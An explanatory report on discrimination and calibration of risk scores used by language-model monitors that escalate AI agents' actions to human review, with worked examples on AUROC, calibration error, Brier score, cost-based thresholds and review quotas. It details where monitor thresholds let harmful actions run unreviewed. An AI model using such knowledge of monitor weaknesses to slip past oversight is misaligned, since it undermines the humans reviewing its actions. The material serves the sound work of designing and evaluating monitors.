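# Discrimination and calibration in language-model risk scores, and what an escalation threshold requires

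## Risk scores, escalation thresholds, ranking and calibration

A risk score is a number attached to an action or an input, and it should rise with the chance of harm. Such scores have become common around AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf. Before a proposed action runs, a monitor (often another language model) scores it. An action that scores above a threshold is escalated, meaning it goes to a human for review, and an action that scores below the threshold runs without review. The threshold usually stays the same from the agent's first action of the day to its thousandth.

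Risk scores can discriminate, meaning that harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, whatever the values are. They can also be calibrated, meaning that the values match frequencies, so that 30% of the actions scored 0.3 turn out to be harmful. A set of scores can have either property without the other. Which one a fixed threshold needs depends mostly on how someone chose the threshold. The theory is cleanest when the threshold is computed from the cost of a review and the cost of a missed harm, which takes little more than arithmetic.

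### What the number stands for

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles actions that would leave its sandbox, the part of the machine where it may act freely. A separate agent approves or denies them. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The March 2026 code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, which looks like an earlier version of the feature, lets the reviewer approve an action by itself only if the risk score is below 80.

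Risk scores are built in very different ways, and many are not probabilities. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) defines risk as the probability of harm times its impact times the exposure, meaning how many assets or people the action touches. A small chance of severe harm and a large chance of minor harm can therefore get the same score. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) adds up four factors (the action's risk class, how stale the agent's information is, conflicts with other commands, and competition for resources) with hand-chosen weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A score of 0.5 on that scale does not mean a 50% chance of harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, prompts a language model for an integer from 0 to 100 whenever fixed rules do not settle the case.

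A score produced by statistical training is not necessarily a probability. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give a score from 0 to 1 to each tap or swipe that a phone agent proposes. Because unsafe actions are rare, they gave harmful examples extra weight in training, which is common practice. The score s that minimises this weighted loss satisfies s/(1 − s) = ω · p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm and ω is the extra weight. With a weight of 10, a perfectly trained model would give an action with a 5% chance of harm a score of 0.34. *CORA* needs only a score that rises with the risk, so the weighting causes it no problem, but reading 0.34 as a 34% chance of harm would overstate the risk about sevenfold.

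*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sensibly limits what risk scores can determine. Some constraints, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval, belong in fixed rules that no score can override. The score determines only whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

### A thousand actions and five scorers

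One example will carry the definitions. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, and they fall into four groups that a monitor can tell apart. Of the 1,000, 57 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) is 5.7%. Five scorers rate the same actions:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful actions | 7 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
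| Harm rate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Scorer 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Scorer 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Scorer 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Scorer 5 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Scorer 1 matches the harm rate in every group. Scorer 2 overstates every risk, and scorer 3 understates them all. Scorer 4 is too extreme at both ends, and scorer 5 gives every action the base rate. Real monitors produce many more distinct scores, and nobody knows the true harm rates beforehand, but using four groups keeps the arithmetic short enough to check.

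### Ranking

With a threshold of 0.10 on scorer 1, the 100 actions in groups C and D go to a human. They include 40 of the 57 harmful actions, so the detection rate (the share of harmful actions above the threshold) is 70.2%. They also include 60 of the 943 harmless actions, so the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions above the threshold) is 6.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful actions above the threshold and the share of harmless actions below it, here 70.2% and 93.6%, which gives 81.9%.

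A lower cut raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. If one plots the first against the second for every possible cut, the result is the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, which Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace to post-war research on radar signals. The area under it is the AUROC, and it has a simpler reading. Draw one harmful and one harmless action at random. The AUROC is the probability that the harmful one has the higher score, with a tie counting one half:

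AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ · P(S₊ = S₋)

where S₊ is the score of the harmful action and S₋ that of the harmless one. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

For scorer 1 there are 57 × 943 = 53,751 pairs of one harmful and one harmless action. Each of the 16 harmful actions in group D outscores the 939 harmless actions in A, B and C and ties with the 4 in its own group, so it gets 939 + 4 × 0.5 = 941 points. The 24 harmful actions in C get 911 points each, the 10 in B get 788, and the 7 in A get 346.5, all from ties. The total is 47,225.5, and dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.879.

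These sums used only which of two scores was higher, so replacing every score s by g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, leaves the AUROC unchanged. Scorers 2, 3 and 4 transform scorer 1 in this way, since all four rank A below B below C below D, so all four have an AUROC of 0.879. Scorer 5 ties every pair and has an AUROC of 0.5.

Unlike AUROC, the number of actions sent to review can change when the scores are rescaled, because keeping the cut at 0.10 is then equivalent to moving it on the original scale. Under scorer 2, every group scores above 0.10, so all 1,000 actions go to review. Under scorer 3, only the 20 actions in group D do. If somebody reprompts, retrains or replaces a monitor, its AUROC can therefore stay the same to three decimal places while it sends fifty times as many actions to the reviewer.

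### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(harm | score = s) = s

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed harm rate in each bin against the score. Scorer 1's four points lie exactly on the diagonal. Scorer 2's points all lie below it because its scores overestimate the harm rate, and scorer 3's all lie above it. Scorer 4's two low-scoring points lie slightly above the diagonal and its two high-scoring points lie below it, with C far below.

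The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ · |hₖ − sₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all cases in bin k, hₖ is the bin's harm rate and sₖ is its average score. With one bin per group, scorer 3 has an ECE of 0.0063 + 0.0080 + 0.0192 + 0.0100 = 0.0435, or about 0.044. Scorer 4 has an ECE of 0.0070 + 0.0060 + 0.0480 + 0.0040 = 0.065. Scorer 2 is much worse, at 0.194. Scorers 1 and 5 both have an ECE of zero.

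Scorer 5 gets its zero by giving every action a score of 0.057. This is perfectly calibrated because 5.7% of the actions are harmful, but the scores don't help a reviewer decide which action to open. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same case to argue that calibration and discrimination are separate properties. It also describes the opposite case, a model that scores every harmless case slightly below 0.5 and every harmful case slightly above. That model's AUROC is 1, but each of its scores is wrong by almost 0.5. With a threshold of exactly 0.5 it would make no mistakes, but with a threshold of 0.10 it would escalate everything.

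ECE has technical weaknesses that matter more when harm is rare. One is that it depends on the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of cases, can change which method looks better. In the example, putting all 1,000 actions into a single bin leaves scorer 3's ECE at 0.0435, because all its errors point the same way, but lowers scorer 4's from 0.065 to 0.039, because its overstatements and understatements partly cancel. This reverses the order of the two scorers without changing any scores. A single bin is an extreme choice, but errors also cancel in wide bins, where the effect is harder to see.

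Small samples also make calibration hard to measure, especially in high-risk bins, which usually hold the fewest actions. Petersen and colleagues warn that the usual estimates of calibration error have a severe bias that depends on sample size. Group D holds only 20 actions. If their true chance of harm is 0.80, the observed rate would vary between samples with a standard error of about 0.09, so even a perfectly calibrated scorer could show a gap there by chance.

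### The Brier score and Murphy's three terms

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and zero means that the scorer gave 1 to every harmful action and 0 to every harmless one. The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull the two apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation than the original. The algebra is brief in any case. Within one group, a share hₖ of the actions is harmful and contributes (1 − sₖ)² each, and the rest contribute sₖ² each. The group's average works out to

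hₖ(1 − sₖ)² + (1 − hₖ)sₖ² = (sₖ − hₖ)² + hₖ(1 − hₖ)

The first piece is the squared calibration gap. The second is the spread of outcomes inside the group, which remains even when the score is exactly right. Averaged over groups, the spread inside them equals the total spread b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, minus the spread between them. So

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(sₖ − hₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(hₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

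Murphy calls the three terms of his Brier score decomposition reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, and zero is the best value. Resolution rewards sorting cases into groups whose harm rates differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no scorer can change it.

In the example, the base-rate term is 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.0538. Scorers 1 to 4 all have a resolution of 0.0173 because they sort the actions into the same groups. Their reliability terms differ, at 0 for scorer 1, 0.0456 for scorer 2, 0.0100 for scorer 3 and 0.0299 for scorer 4. Scorer 5 has a reliability and resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the base-rate term.

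Siegert computes the terms by subtracting Brier scores. The reliability term is the improvement in Brier score from replacing each score with the observed harm rate for that score. Resolution is the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate minus the Brier score of these corrected scores. In the example, scorer 1 is the corrected version of scorers 2, 3 and 4, and scorer 5 is the constant forecast. If continuous scores are binned, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, but the terms computed by subtraction always do.

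### A cut computed from costs

Let a review cost c and a missed harm cost L, with L larger than c. Take an action whose chance of harm is p. If it runs, the expected cost is pL. If a human reviews it, the cost is c, assuming that the reviewer stops every harmful action. Escalation is cheaper when c < pL, which means

escalate when p > c/L

Flores and colleagues trace this cost model to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings. In the running example a review costs 1 and a missed harm costs 10, so the cut is 0.10. Only the ratio matters, so the units can be minutes or money. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) states the same trade-off in terms of confidence. An agent hands a task to a human when the agent's estimated probability of being right falls below a cut that depends on the costs of human labour and of an error. The theorem that there is one best cut assumes that this estimate is perfectly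 calibrated.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, for any four costs. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, G for a harmful action that the review catches, M for a missed harm and R for a harmless action that runs. The best cut is

(F − R) / ((F − R) + (M − G))

With F = G = c, M = L and R = 0, this reduces to c/L. Some cost tables charge only for false alarms and treat a justified review as free, which changes the threshold to c/(c + L), or 0.091 in the example. Elkan objects to such tables because their entries do not share a baseline. His example is a well-known German credit dataset, where refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases. Similarly, a review takes ten minutes of the reviewer's time whether or not the action was dangerous. The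 two conventions give similar thresholds when L is many times c.

The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters more. If the reviewer catches only a share r of the harmful actions reviewed, escalating prevents an expected loss of rpL instead of pL, and the threshold rises to c/(rL). With a reviewer who catches 80%, it rises from 0.10 to 0.125. The rule also treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for a limit on how many reviews a team can handle each day. The threshold stays correct only if a given score still corresponds to the same probability of harm when the base rate changes.

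Here is what a cut of 0.10 does with the five scorers:

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Actions reviewed | Harms missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.879 | 0 | 0.036 | 100 | 17 | 270 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.879 | 0.194 | 0.082 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Scorer 3 | 0.879 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 20 | 41 | 430 |
| Scorer 4 | 0.879 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 100 | 17 | 270 |
| Scorer 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 57 | 570 |

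Four scorers with the same AUROC have costs of 270, 270, 430 and 1,000. Scorer 2 ranks the actions as well as scorer 1 does, but its cost of 1,000 is higher than the 570 cost of having no monitor and letting every action run. Many evaluations of monitors report only AUROC, which cannot distinguish these four scorers.

A lower calibration error does not guarantee a lower cost either. Scorer 3 has a lower ECE than scorer 4, 0.044 against 0.065, but costs 160 more. The decision depends only on whether an error carries the score across the cut, not on the size of the error. For group C, scorer 4 gives 0.90 when the true probability is 0.30, which does no harm because both numbers are above the cut of 0.10. Scorer 3 gives 0.06, a much smaller error, but one that puts the score below the cut. Eighty actions then run unreviewed and 24 of them do damage, at a cost of 240, where reviewing them would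 have cost 80. In general, an action on the wrong side of the cut adds |c − pL| in avoidable cost, and an action on the right side adds none, however inaccurate its score. Scorer 2 loses 630 on group A and 100 on group B in this way, which accounts for the whole difference between 270 and 1,000.

Other familiar measures do no better. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right. Flores and colleagues, who used a language model to do the counting, found that it was the most common metric at two of the three 2024 conferences whose papers they surveyed. Scorer 3 has the highest accuracy, at 95.5%. Scorer 5, which escalates nothing, gets 94.3%, and scorers 1 and 4, which have the lowest cost, get 92.3%. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed harm as equally bad, which amounts to a cost ratio of one half, though hardly anyone who oversees an agent believes they are equally bad.

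The Brier score also ranks scorer 4 below scorer 3, and even below the useless scorer 5. Regret is the excess cost over a perfect detector, in units of L. The Brier score is twice the regret averaged over all cost ratios c/L from 0 to 1, assuming the user always sets the threshold at c/L. Scorer 4 does poorly because it overstates risk for group C, which increases regret at thresholds between 0.30 and 0.90, where a review costs at least 30% as much as the harm it prevents. The average gives these cost ratios the same weight as all others.

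Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over cost ratios that someone might plausibly face. When the average covers only ratios from 0.05 to 0.30, scorers 1 and 4 are exactly equal and scorer 3 is worse than both. Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal on real data, in models that predict breast cancer risk to guide decisions about preventive treatment. One model, adjusted to focus on risks near 2%, had the worst overall Brier score of the four models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But between 1.66% and 3%, where guidelines put the treatment threshold, it was the best of the four.

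A cost-based cut can work with badly calibrated scores, but calibration still matters, because Scorer 4 gets the right answer at 0.10 through luck. If the owner decides that a missed harm costs 25 instead of 10, the cut moves to 0.04, and group B, with a true harm rate of 0.05, should now go to a human. Scorer 1 puts the group above the new cut, for a total cost of 475. Scorer 4 gives it 0.02, so the group runs without review and the total cost is 525. Calibrated scores fall on the right side of every cut, while miscalibrated scores do so only for some. The decision at a given cut depends on calibration near that cut. This is a weaker requirement than a small ECE over the whole range, but a small ECE does not guarantee it.

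Calibration cannot add information to a score. Scorer 5 is calibrated, so c/L is the best escalation threshold for its scores, but using that threshold means letting everything run.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Flores and colleagues also derive the cost-based rule in a way that covers uncalibrated scores. They write the average cost as a function of the cut and find its minimum, which is at the score where the harm rate among actions with exactly that score equals c/L. For a calibrated score, that cut is c/L itself. For any other score whose harm rate rises with its value, the best cut is somewhere else on the scale, and finding it takes labelled data. With the original costs, scorer 2 needs a cut between 0.40 and 0.60 and scorer 3 needs one between 0.01 and 0.06, and both would then cost 270. Elkan recommends finding the cut from labelled data for naive Bayes, a simple statistical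 method whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but whose ranking is roughly right.

Choosing a threshold on labelled data is threshold tuning, but many papers call it calibration. Turan's paper uses the word in its title and in the heading of its method section, which describes a sweep over possible thresholds, with the missed dangers and false alarms at each. Turan notes in the limitations that the paper has no ECE or reliability analysis yet. The usage is open and harmless there, but a reader who skims could think Turan had checked whether a score of 70 means a 70% probability.

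*CORA* uses both meanings within a few lines. Feng and colleagues "calibrate" the boundary between executing an action and holding it back, using a method called conformal risk control, and they promise that the guarantee holds regardless of the model's "raw calibration quality". The procedure takes n labelled actions that played no part in training, sets a budget α for harm, and picks the highest cut for which

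(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With a budget of 2% on the 1,000 actions, the cut may let through at most 19 harmful ones. Groups A and B contain 17, and adding C would bring the total to 41, so the method holds back C and D. The result is the same for scorers 1 to 4, with cuts just below 0.30, 0.60, 0.06 and 0.90 respectively. The method uses only the ranking, and the paper's promise about raw calibration quality is correct, provided that future actions resemble the labelled ones. The budget limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a share of the actions that run. In the example these shares are 1.7% and 1.9%, and the gap widens as the method holds back more actions.

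The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, uses clearer terms. Its credit-data example uses a tool called TunedThresholdClassifierCV to choose the cutoff that minimises a stated cost. In this report, "calibration" means agreement between score and frequency, and "threshold tuning" means choosing a cutoff.

Recalibrating a score and tuning its cutoff are related, which may be why "calibration" came to be used for both. Flores and colleagues cite a theoretical result that choosing the best cutoff for a poorly calibrated score is equivalent to remapping the score to match observed frequencies and then cutting at c/L. The two methods lead to the same decisions as long as c and L stay fixed. If they change, a recalibrated score only needs a new value of c/L, while a tuned cutoff has to be chosen again using the labelled data.

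## Two models and three ways of setting a threshold

A developer who compares two monitors often does not know what a missed harm will cost the teams that later use them. Without that cost there is no c/L to serve as the cut, so the developer falls back on a summary number such as AUROC or the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, start from two models on which those numbers disagree. Model A, a naive Bayes classifier, has an AUROC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33. Model B, a decision tree, has an AUROC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. A ranks cases better, and B has the smaller squared error. (The preprint carries a 2018 date, but the journal version, *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012), came out earlier.)

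We can't yet say which model is better, because a score leads to a decision only once there is a rule for setting the threshold.

### Three rules and six losses

Let k be the false alarm's share of the two errors' combined cost. A false alarm wastes the review cost c, and a missed harm costs L − c more than the review that would have stopped it. These sum to L, so k = c/L, or 0.10 in the running example. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues discuss positive and negative cases in general and reverse this scale, but their results also apply to harmful and harmless actions.

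The fixed cut escalates every case that scores above 0.5, whatever the costs are. Naive Bayes and decision trees do this by default. The cost-based cut escalates every case that scores above k. The quantile cut instead sorts the cases by score, lets the lowest-scoring share k run and escalates the rest. At k = 0.10, it sends 90% of cases to review, even if all of them score below 0.01.

Since nobody knows k in advance, the comparison averages the loss over all values of k from 0 to 1, each equally likely:

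| Rule | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Cost-based cut at k | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Quantile cut | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B does better with a fixed or cost-based threshold, and model A does better with a quantile threshold. A ranks cases well, but its scores are poorly calibrated. It scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one 79% of the time, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it misclassifies 51% of cases. Fixed and cost-based thresholds are chosen independently of the model, so miscalibrated scores put cases on the wrong side of them. A quantile threshold depends only on how the model ranks the cases. B is better calibrated but ranks cases less well, and its loss is almost the same with the cost-based and quantile thresholds.

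Model A with a quantile threshold has the lowest of the six losses. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have rejected model A, and one who looked only at AUROC might have deployed it with a threshold of 0.5.

### Why each rule has its own measure

Each rule has a familiar metric that gives its expected loss. The loss is 2k for a false alarm and 2(1 − k) for a missed harm, so at k = ½ both errors have a loss of 1 and the expected loss is the error rate.

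With a fixed threshold, the same cases are misclassified at every k. The weights 2k and 2(1 − k) both average 1 over k, so the expected loss is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Accuracy is 49% for A and 62.5% for B.

With a cost-based cut, a harmful action that scores s runs whenever k is above s, and a harmless action that scores s goes to review whenever k is below s. Their average costs are

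∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − k) dk = (1 − s)²  and  ∫₀ˢ 2k dk = s²

These are the squared errors that make up the Brier score, so the expected loss is the Brier score. Allan Murphy published a version of this result for weather forecasts in 1966. (For model B the paper's first table has 0.24 and its loss table 0.231. The two should be equal.)

The quantile cut reduces to the same argument. Replace each score by its rank u, the share of all cases that score lower. Cutting at the k-quantile of the scores is the same as cutting the ranks at k, so the expected loss is the Brier score of the ranks. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the average of u² equal to 1/3. A random harmful case outranks half of the other harmful cases and a share of the harmless ones equal to AUROC, so its average rank is b/2 + (1 − b) · AUROC, where b is the base rate. Putting this into the average of (1 − u)² for harmful cases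 and u² for harmless ones gives

expected loss = 1/3 + b(1 − b)(1 − 2 · AUROC)

With b = ½, the formula gives the table's values of 0.188 and 0.248. AUROC therefore measures an expected loss, but only for people who set their thresholds by quantile.

The quantile cut is a bad rule when harm is rare, because the costs alone set the number of reviews, regardless of how much harm there is to find. Even when half the cases are harmful, a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/12. At the 5.7% base rate of the thousand-action example, a perfect ranking has a loss of 0.280 and a random one 0.333. Scorers 1 to 4, which all have an AUROC of 0.879, have a loss of 0.293. With a cost-based cut, their losses equal their Brier scores, which are between 0.036 and 0.082.

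Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a version that accounts for the base rate by multiplying each error's cost by how common its class is. At k = 0.10, missed harms weigh 0.9 × 0.057 = 0.051 and false alarms 0.1 × 0.943 = 0.094, so missed harms make up 35% of the total. The rule picks the threshold at which the detection rate and the false-alarm rate average 35%. On the thousand actions, this escalates all of group D and most of group C, about 90 actions instead of 900, which is close to the 100 that should be escalated given the true harm rates.

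### Hand's objection to AUROC

The statistician David Hand had attacked AUROC as a measure of decisions a few years earlier. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, starts from a user who always picks the cut with the lowest cost. Each cost ratio then has its own best cut, so averaging a model's losses over cuts means averaging them over cost ratios. Hand showed that AUROC is an average of this kind. For calibrated scores,

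AUROC = 1 − (average regret) / (2b(1 − b))

where regret is again the excess cost over a perfect detector and the average runs over the cases, with each case's own score as the cost ratio. The weight of a cost ratio is thus the share of cases to which the model happens to give that score.

Scorer 1 gives 70% of the actions a score of 0.01, so its AUROC puts 70% of the weight on a cost ratio of 0.01. It puts 20% on 0.05, 8% on 0.30 and 2% on 0.80. The regrets at those ratios are 0.0094, 0.0192, 0.0299 and 0.0114. Their weighted average is 0.0131, which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.879. Scorer 5 gives every action a score of 0.057, so its AUROC of 0.5 depends only on its loss at a cost ratio of 0.057. Comparing the two AUROCs therefore means comparing the monitors' losses at different cost ratios. Neither AUROC gives any weight to the losses of a team whose ratio is 0.10.

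Hand calls this nonsensical. How much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm depends on the problem, not the classifier. Letting it vary between classifiers is like measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. The proposed replacement, the H measure, averages the loss over the same distribution of cost ratios for every model. Users who know something about how serious each error is for them should supply their own distribution. The default distribution is symmetric and peaks at ½. It suits agent monitoring poorly because only 2.8% of its weight lies below a ratio of 0.10.

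Two years later, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept the algebra but reject the premise that users always find the best cut. Some users don't know about ROC curves, and the best cut on validation data may not be the best on new data. If a user instead takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the cut, regardless of costs, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss again falls linearly as AUROC rises. The averaging over costs and over cases is now done the same way for every model. The quantile cut keeps this property and lowers the expected loss by exactly 1/6, which is the reduction that comes from knowing the costs when setting cuts by rank.

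The reply is correct, but its defense of AUROC depends on threshold rules that hardly anyone would choose on purpose, such as using the score of a randomly drawn past action as the escalation threshold. Hand's objection still applies if a team computes its threshold from costs.

Hand later conceded a case where his objection to AUROC does not apply. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, first show that the objection holds even without mentioning costs. AUROC is also a linear function of the share of cases classified correctly, averaged over cuts drawn from the model's own scores. Those cuts depend on the classifier, but someone who would act at a 90% probability with one classifier should act at 90% with any other. A fraud team that can investigate only a fixed number of transactions, however, should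 use different probability cuts for different classifiers, because each has to yield the same number of investigations. AUROC is then a coherent average over possible review shares, but it treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos think is seldom if ever appropriate. For example, a team that might review 1% to 5% of an agent's actions has little use for knowing how a classifier performs when 60% are reviewed.

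### Independent decisions and quotas

Flores and colleagues turn this distinction into a guide for choosing metrics. The choice depends on whether each case gets its own decision or a fixed budget limits attention to the K highest scores, and on whether the threshold, or K, is known when somebody chooses the model.

| | Each case on its own | Only the top K cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or K known | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision@K, recall@K |
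| Cut or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUC-PR |

Net benefit at a cut t is the share of all cases that are harmful and caught, minus t/(1 − t) times the share that are false alarms. Precision@K is the share of the K reviewed cases that turn out harmful, and recall@K is the share of all harmful cases that are among the K. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it averages regret over cost ratios c, but it weights each ratio by 1/(c(1 − c)), so very small and very large ratios count more. Someone guarding against rare, severe harms may prefer it for that reason.

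Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, used accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, a fairness and accountability conference. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% used AUROC and 33.6% used accuracy. The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML. Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use metrics suited to known thresholds or quotas, while most real decisions are independent and have uncertain thresholds.

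The counts of metrics seem reasonably reliable because a second, stronger language model repeated the count and the authors checked a handful of papers by hand. The claim about real decisions has less support. The second model suggested that the decisions were overwhelmingly independent, but the authors left decision type out of their summary because judging it took more complex reasoning.

### Why a quota needs only ranking

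Suppose a team can review exactly K actions and takes the K highest scores. If H actions are harmful in total and T of them are among the K, the cost is

cK + L(H − T)

Every term except T is the same for all monitors, so the monitor with the lowest total cost is the one that puts the largest number of harmful actions in the top K. Flores and colleagues give the same algebra and point out that precision@K and recall@K must rank monitors identically, since both are T divided by a constant.

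T depends only on which actions fill the top K places, so changing the scores without changing their order has no effect. With a quota of 100 on the thousand actions, scorers 1 to 4 all send groups C and D to review, catching 40 harmful actions at a total cost of 100 + 170 = 270. At a fixed threshold of 0.10, their costs ranged from 270 to 1,000. Scorer 5 gives every action the same score, so the team would review 100 at random, catching 5.7 harmful actions on average at an average cost of 613.

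AUROC is still only a rough guide to T, because it also rises with good ordering far below the top K. Suppose a sixth scorer gives groups C and D the same score but ranks the 10 harmful actions in group B above the 190 harmless ones. Its AUROC would be 0.889, higher than scorer 1's 0.879, but with a quota of 20 it would catch 8 harmful actions on average, compared with 16 for scorer 1.

Calibration matters again when the team chooses K. Raising the quota from 100 to 300 would add the 200 actions in group B. Those reviews cost 200 and stop 10 harms worth 100 in total. A ranking shows that group B comes next, but not that reviewing it costs more than the harm it prevents. Applying a quota directly also requires seeing all the actions before choosing which to review. An agent that needs approval now cannot wait for the day's ranking, so the team has to convert the quota into a score threshold,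 such as the score that 10% of last month's actions exceeded. The conversion doesn't need calibration either, but the threshold matches the quota only while the distribution of scores stays the same.

### Why tuning a cut amounts to recalibrating

Someone with labelled data can skip all three rules and pick the cut with the lowest total cost. Scorer 2 gives groups A to D the scores 0.15, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. Its best cut lies between 0.15 and 0.40 at a cost ratio of 0.04, between 0.40 and 0.60 at 0.10, and between 0.60 and 0.90 at 0.50. As the ratio rises from 0 to 1, the best cut moves past 0.15 at a ratio of 0.01, past 0.40 at 0.05, past 0.60 at 0.30 and past 0.90 at 0.80. Those four ratios are the groups' harm rates, so the list of best cuts is a table for converting scorer 2's scores into true frequencies. Tuning the cut for a single cost ratio recovers one point of that table.

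Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this in general. With the best cut at every k, the expected loss equals the model's Brier score after recalibration with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm sorts the labelled cases by score, merges neighbouring groups wherever the harm rate falls as the score rises, and replaces each score with the harm rate of its merged group. Recalibrating the two models this way lowers the loss from 0.328 to 0.095 for A and from 0.231 to 0.209 for B. So miscalibrated scores account for 0.233 of A's loss with a cost-based cut and 0.022 of B's, and A is much better than B after recalibration. Flores and colleagues report that Pfohl and colleagues confirmed the equivalence empirically in a 2022 study of fairness in healthcare models.

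These losses are a best case, because they come from choosing the cuts and measuring the loss on the same data. Pool adjacent violators tends to overfit when labelled cases are few. Platt scaling, a simpler correction that fits one S-shaped curve to all the scores, then does better. If the labelled set is small or biased, the corrected probabilities can be worse than the originals. This is likely when harm is rare. Group B has 200 actions and a true harm rate of 0.05, so at a cost ratio of 0.04 it should go to review. About one in five samples of that size would have a harm rate below 0.04, and a team that tuned its cut on such a sample would let the whole group run.

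## Income predictions from language models: good ranking, poor decisions at a cut of 0.5

Model A in the previous section, a naive Bayes classifier, ranked cases well but misclassified about half of them at a cut of 0.5. Language models can fail in the same way. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 language models, without training them for the task, on predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

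Cruz and colleagues drew 160,000 working people at random from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey for 2018 and turned each record into a list of ten facts, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, sex and race. They then asked about income as a multiple-choice question, with A for below $50,000 and B for above. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the score is the probability of B divided by the combined probability of A and B. Models tend to give more probability to one position in a list of answers, so the researchers also asked with the options swapped and averaged the two scores. For comparison, they trained two ordinary statistical models on 1.5 million other records. Logistic regression combines the ten facts in a single weighted formula, and XGBoost adds up many small decision trees.

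### Why income is a better test than a quiz

Most tests of language models use questions with a definite right answer, which makes it hard to tell calibration from knowledge. A model that knows nearly every answer can assign 99% probability to each one and be well calibrated, because it is right about 99% of the time.

The ten census facts do not determine anyone's income. Suppose 1,000 people share all ten, and 600 of them earn more than $50,000. The right score for each of them is 0.60. A model that scores them all at 0.99 has the same accuracy at a cut of 0.5 as one that scores them at 0.60, and the two differ only in calibration. XGBoost was trained on 1.5 million labelled records and its ECE rounded to zero, yet it classified only 82% of people correctly. Much of the remaining error presumably comes from things the ten facts leave out.

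Judging the risk of an agent's action is more like predicting a person's income than answering a quiz question. A monitor that reads a command to delete a folder usually can't tell whether anybody still needs the files, so the true risk of many actions lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

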